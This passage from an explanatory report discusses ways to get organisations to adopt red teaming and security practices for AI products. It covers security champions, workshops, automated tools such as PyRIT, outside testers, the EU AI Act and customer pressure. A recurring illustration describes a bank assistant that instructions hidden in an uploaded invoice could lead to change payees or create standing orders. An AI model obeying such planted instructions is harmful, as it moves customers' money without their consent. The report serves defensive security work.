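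Security champions have had mixed results in ordinary software. Sasse, Wichmann and colleagues (2023), in *Security Champions Without Support*, followed a large e-commerce company that appointed champions in five development teams. Using a standard scale of security practices, they found that uptake varied widely between the teams. The champions differed in knowledge and commitment, but they agreed that the company's security experts and managers gave them too little support. *Facilitating Security Champions in software projects*, based on a survey of 73 champions and 11 interviews at a large Norwegian software house, likewise found that champions' motivations differed notably. A company that says it has champions may therefore have anyone from a trained enthusiast with a day a week for the role to someone who was given it without volunteering.

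The authority of the person leading the effort probably matters as much as their enthusiasm. In the workshops at eight organisations, Weir and colleagues scored how far each group had involved product managers in security decisions, on a scale where 4 meant this was part of normal work. The score rose by an average of three points in the four groups whose line manager led the sessions, two points in the two groups led by security specialists, and half a point in the two led by ordinary developers. Eight groups are too few to rule out other causes, and a manager who agrees to run security workshops probably cares about the subject already. Still, a company that appoints a junior developer as champion would be wise to make the line manager responsible for giving that person time.

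The champion in the team that builds the bank's assistant might spend half a day a week checking whether a stranger's text can reach any function the team is about to add. They would also need the right to call in the red team without first persuading the product manager.

### Training that lasted and training that did not

Poller, Kocksch and colleagues (2017), in *Can security become a routine?*, followed a software development group of about 15 people during and after a visit from security consultants. The consultants tested the group's product, reported its weaknesses and gave a training session. Group members came to understand security better and dealt with the reported weaknesses during their usual phase for stabilising the product, but they went on developing new features as before. They acknowledged that something needed to change, but defended the way of organising work that prevented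 that change.

Two reasons stand out in Weir and colleagues' summary of the study. The group was under pressure to add functions, and its procedures did not support a goal such as "improving security". A team that plans its work as a list of features has an obvious place for a new export button but not for better security.

The consultants were asked to challenge and teach the group, not to advise it on changing its routines. The study therefore shows that teaching alone didn't change those routines, but it doesn't show that consultants can't change them. The result fits what often happens after a single red-team test. The bank's developers might fix the hidden-text attack in a week, then let the assistant create standing orders next quarter without asking whether an invoice could make it set one up.

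An earlier study by three of the same researchers, *Penetration Tests a Turning Point in Security Practices?* (Türpe, Kocksch and Poller, 2016), had a similar result. They observed a major software vendor for a year after a penetration test. The test made developers more aware of security, but lasting change was difficult where the organisation's structure didn't reflect security, for example where nobody had the job of speaking for it. Weir and colleagues instead blame the consultant who ran the workshop for pointing out problems without offering many solutions. The two explanations are compatible, and a company can address both by asking testers to propose repairs and naming someone to argue for those repairs when the team plans its work.

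Weir and colleagues had more success at two of three organisations. They held about six hours of workshops over three months. The workshops needed no security expert, and developers mostly learned from one another. The first team realised that its customers were competitors who might attack one another's data. It began checking permissions more carefully and automatically searching for outdated software components with known weaknesses. The second team, which trained students for technical jobs, started to assess threats at the beginning of a project. The third, which was already good at security, made no changes that the researchers could attribute to the workshops.

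A year later, the first team was still running its automatic search and the second was teaching threat assessment to new students. The third organisation did not respond, and only one of its interviewees still worked there. The study had no comparison team, and the lead researcher both ran the workshops and studied the results. Even so, one-year follow-ups are rare in this field.

Two of the first team's own ideas had lapsed. It had studied common types of weakness one by one, but stopped because it had no time to deal with the problems people raised. It had also tried something close to red teaming, in which one member secretly introduced security defects to see whether colleagues reviewing the code would catch them. The member doing this didn't enjoy it, and the exercise ended partly because of the embarrassment when someone was accused of sabotage over a genuine mistake. The practices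 that lasted were part of the normal process.

The workshops cost much less than the bank's $60,000 red-team test. The first team spent about 58 person-hours on them and the facilitator about 15, or about $7,300 at an assumed $100 an hour. The workshops can't replace the test, because a discussion doesn't show how a model behaves, but they could help a team decide what to test.

The later workshops at eight organisations also dealt with the product manager's priorities. Developers first played a game in which they chose security improvements on a limited budget, as a product manager would. In another session they worked out how to present improvements as benefits to customers instead of warning about disasters. Weir and colleagues found that product managers became notably more engaged with security in four groups and somewhat more in two. Whether a product manager had attended made almost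 no difference, which surprised the researchers.

One web development company began offering its clients gold, silver and bronze levels of security. Levels like these give product managers a reason to care about security, but they suit some products better than others, because a client who chooses bronze may accept a risk that falls on somebody else. A bank, for example, shouldn't be able to save money on its AI assistant by exposing its customers to forged invoices.

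### Defences built into familiar tools

Toolmakers could build defences for engineers who lack the time and knowledge to do it themselves. Many of the model builders whom Mink and colleagues interviewed said this would help immensely. One would look for a ready-made Python package, and another would start with the functions of Google Cloud, where the team already ran its model. One engineer said that working from a research paper instead, and trying to reproduce its results, was "never straightforward".

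None of the 21 participants in Mink and colleagues' study knew of any toolkits for attacking and defending models, although several already existed. One participant thought that a mention in the TensorFlow library would make them better known. The researchers also suggest that companies should require engineers to evaluate models with such toolkits, or have security teams recommend them. Earlier research had found that developers adopt security tools mainly when colleagues or others they trust recommend them.

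Making security tools easy to access doesn't guarantee that developers will use them. Weir and colleagues cite a survey of about 50 developers, whose most important reason for adopting automated security tools was seeing colleagues use them. In another study they cite, 21 students and six professionals tried a tool that warned them about insecure code as they wrote it. They didn't mind the warnings, but still needed a reason to act on them, even when the fix was fairly easy. Android app developers could remove many weaknesses just by updating the libraries they used, but the updates often broke the app.

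Mink and colleagues suggest starting with light monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs because, unlike some other defences, it doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. The monitoring software's warnings should be clear to people outside security and include next steps. The software also has to protect privacy, which matters when the model is an assistant that reads payslips.

Built-in tools can protect the bank only against problems their makers foresaw. A cloud company can filter common prompt injections for all its customers, but it doesn't know that the bank's assistant must never change a payee. The bank has to write that test itself, and could then run it automatically whenever the model or its instructions change. Familiar names can also make people careless, as happened in 2020 with the analysts who trusted popular libraries.

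### Automated red teaming

Automated red teaming could make up for a shortage of testers and time. PyRIT, a free toolkit from Microsoft, generates attacks on AI systems and scores the responses. When it released PyRIT in 2024, Microsoft said its team had used the toolkit in one exercise to produce and evaluate several thousand malicious prompts in hours instead of weeks. Microsoft's figure measures speed and doesn't show whether the team found more serious flaws than it would have found by hand.

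AI models can now write thousands of attacks with little human help, as one did in the 2026 study of red-teaming instructions. A bank with two testers could use a model to write a similar number overnight.

Of the 15 red teamers Ren and colleagues interviewed, 11 had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on them. They said existing tools were inaccurate, performed poorly or didn't suit their needs. A tester at a social media company said that some content still needed human review. The paper appeared in November 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since the interviews, so accuracy is probably less of a problem now. Unsuitability may remain a problem for longer, because even an excellent automated attacker needs somebody to specify what the organisation most needs to prevent.

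A few interviewees used AI for part of their red teaming. One needed a large amount of convincing misinformation to test a system, but scripts that collected it from the web found little of good quality. The tester had ChatGPT write many versions of each example, and the rest of the team adopted the method. The red team then began to lead the exercises, which the larger blue team had dominated. A university researcher in the same study thought human experts would still have to supply the first examples and principles in each field for a tool to learn from.

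Judging the results is often harder than producing them. Suppose software holds 10,000 conversations about mortgage arrears with the bank's assistant, and 50 contain dangerous advice. An AI judge that catches 90% of the dangerous replies and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones will flag 45 dangerous replies and 199 harmless ones, so fewer than one flagged reply in five is a real problem. The arrears expert then has to read 244 conversations instead of 10,000. But the judge misses five dangerous replies, and someone has to check a sample of the unflagged conversations to discover that it misses any.

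Automation can do much of the repetitive work, such as rewording an attack, running it 150 times, counting the successes and retrying every old attack after an update. It may also help with one of the scarcest skills, telling a real repair from one that stops only the known attack, because software can quickly retry the invoice instruction in many disguised forms. People still have to decide which harms are unacceptable to the bank and how many failures justify a delay, find out what the payment function does in practice, and get a reluctant manager to pay for a repair.

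Ren and colleagues suggest that automated tools could help with this last task if they let red teamers present findings in terms the organisation already values. A manager may well find a measured failure rate more persuasive than one tester's alarming anecdote. But the company may start to value the number of attacks for its own sake. A report of ten thousand insults aimed at the chatbot looks thorough even if nobody has tested what happens when a user uploads an invoice.

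### Outside testers

A startup with 12 employees can't keep a red team on staff, and Mink and colleagues doubt that small companies can always afford even a specialist consultant. Hiring external testers for a week may still be realistic. They bring skills the company lacks and don't depend on its managers for promotion.

Outside firms depend on the client's managers for payment. Ren and colleagues found that these firms often negotiate their test plans with the client, whose priorities then limit what they test. A client can exclude its assistant's payment function from the test and still truthfully announce that independent experts have examined the assistant. The studies of penetration tests show that organisations can also waste money on testing by fixing the listed weaknesses and changing nothing else.

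A small company can get more from a short test by preparing for it. In the 2022 workshops, three employees of a 20-person surveying company listed and ranked the threats to their mapping software despite having little security knowledge. A startup could do the same in an afternoon and give the list to its outside testers, who would then need less time to learn what the product does. The startup should also let the testers look for threats that aren't on the list, and keep part of the budget for a second visit. If it buys five days, it could use three for the first round of attacks and two for checking the fixes.

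Many small companies build on the same few models, so they could also share what testers learn. Majumdar and colleagues propose coordination centres that would receive reports of AI flaws in a standard format and pass them to everyone affected. Meta, for instance, could subscribe to reports about a particular version of its Llama model. Majumdar and colleagues also want legal protection for outside researchers who follow agreed rules and act in good faith. These measures would help a startup that needs its supplier to fix a flaw, but only if companies report flaws they would rather keep quiet.

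### Law and customers' demands

A legal duty can lead organisations to adopt red teaming when they would otherwise give it low priority. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk" to carry out adversarial testing and document it. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold that only very large training runs reach. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break it since August 2026.

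This duty doesn't cover most organisations that use AI, including a bank that builds an assistant on another company's model. The model's developer has to test the model but doesn't know how the bank has connected it to customers' accounts. The invoice attack could therefore succeed in a product even if all its suppliers have complied with Article 55.

Whether legal duties lead to real testing depends on what the regulator checks. In the Kiteworks data, organisations affected by the AI Act had red teamed more often than others, but in China, official lists of forbidden words produced only narrow tests. Ren and colleagues say that university red teamers often reported findings directly to regulators, while companies largely avoided doing so. A regulator that reads only the companies' documents may therefore learn least about the most widely used products.

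Customers can create similar pressure without a law. A year after the workshops at three organisations, an architect in the first team told Weir and colleagues that customers now asked stringent security questions at every sale, and that the company couldn't sell its product without satisfactory answers. Developers at the third organisation said that compliance checks, certification and new legislation had increased interest in security and led to improvements. At the small surveying company in the 2022 study, the developers had their list of improvements ready but waited until new clients wanted them. The company then won contracts that required nearly everything on the list, and the developers made the improvements.

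These examples concern ordinary security, and a customer who doesn't understand AI may ask questions that are easy to satisfy, such as "Do you red team your models?" The bank would learn more by asking its supplier how often instructions hidden in uploaded documents succeeded, in how many attempts and on which version, and what happened when the testers tried again after the repair. A supplier that has done only the paperwork can't easily answer those questions. Large customers are much better placed than small ones to insist on answers, and the people who upload invoices to the bank's app have almost no power to do so.

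### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Barrier it addresses | How to carry it out | Evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing from design onwards | Late findings threaten finished work | Trace attacks on a drawing, then test each version | Developers at eight organisations could assess threats without training; no trial with AI | Nobody has the power or the will to stop a release |
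| Security champions | Isolated teams, no clear owner | Give a team member time, training and a manager's backing | Mixed results in five teams at one company | The champion lacks support, or colleagues leave security to the champion |
| Joint training | Lack of knowledge, low priority | Short workshops on the team's own product, with a place for the results in its plans | Some practices lasted a year in two of three teams; teaching alone didn't change routines in another group | Developers learn but keep their old routines |
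| Built-in defences | Lack of time and expertise | Put checks into libraries and cloud platforms | Engineers want them; little evidence of effect | They miss dangers specific to one product |
| Automated red teaming | Too few testers, too little time | Let software write, repeat and score attacks, with people checking samples | Large savings of time reported by Microsoft; 11 of 15 red teamers did not rely on such tools | The number of attacks becomes the goal |
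| Outside testers | No specialists on the staff | Prepare a list of threats, buy a short test and pay for a second visit | Penetration tests raised awareness | The client narrows the test or fixes only the listed flaws |
| Law and customers' demands | Low priority | Require results and proof of repair | Customers' questions and contracts led to security work at two companies | Companies test only what someone will check |
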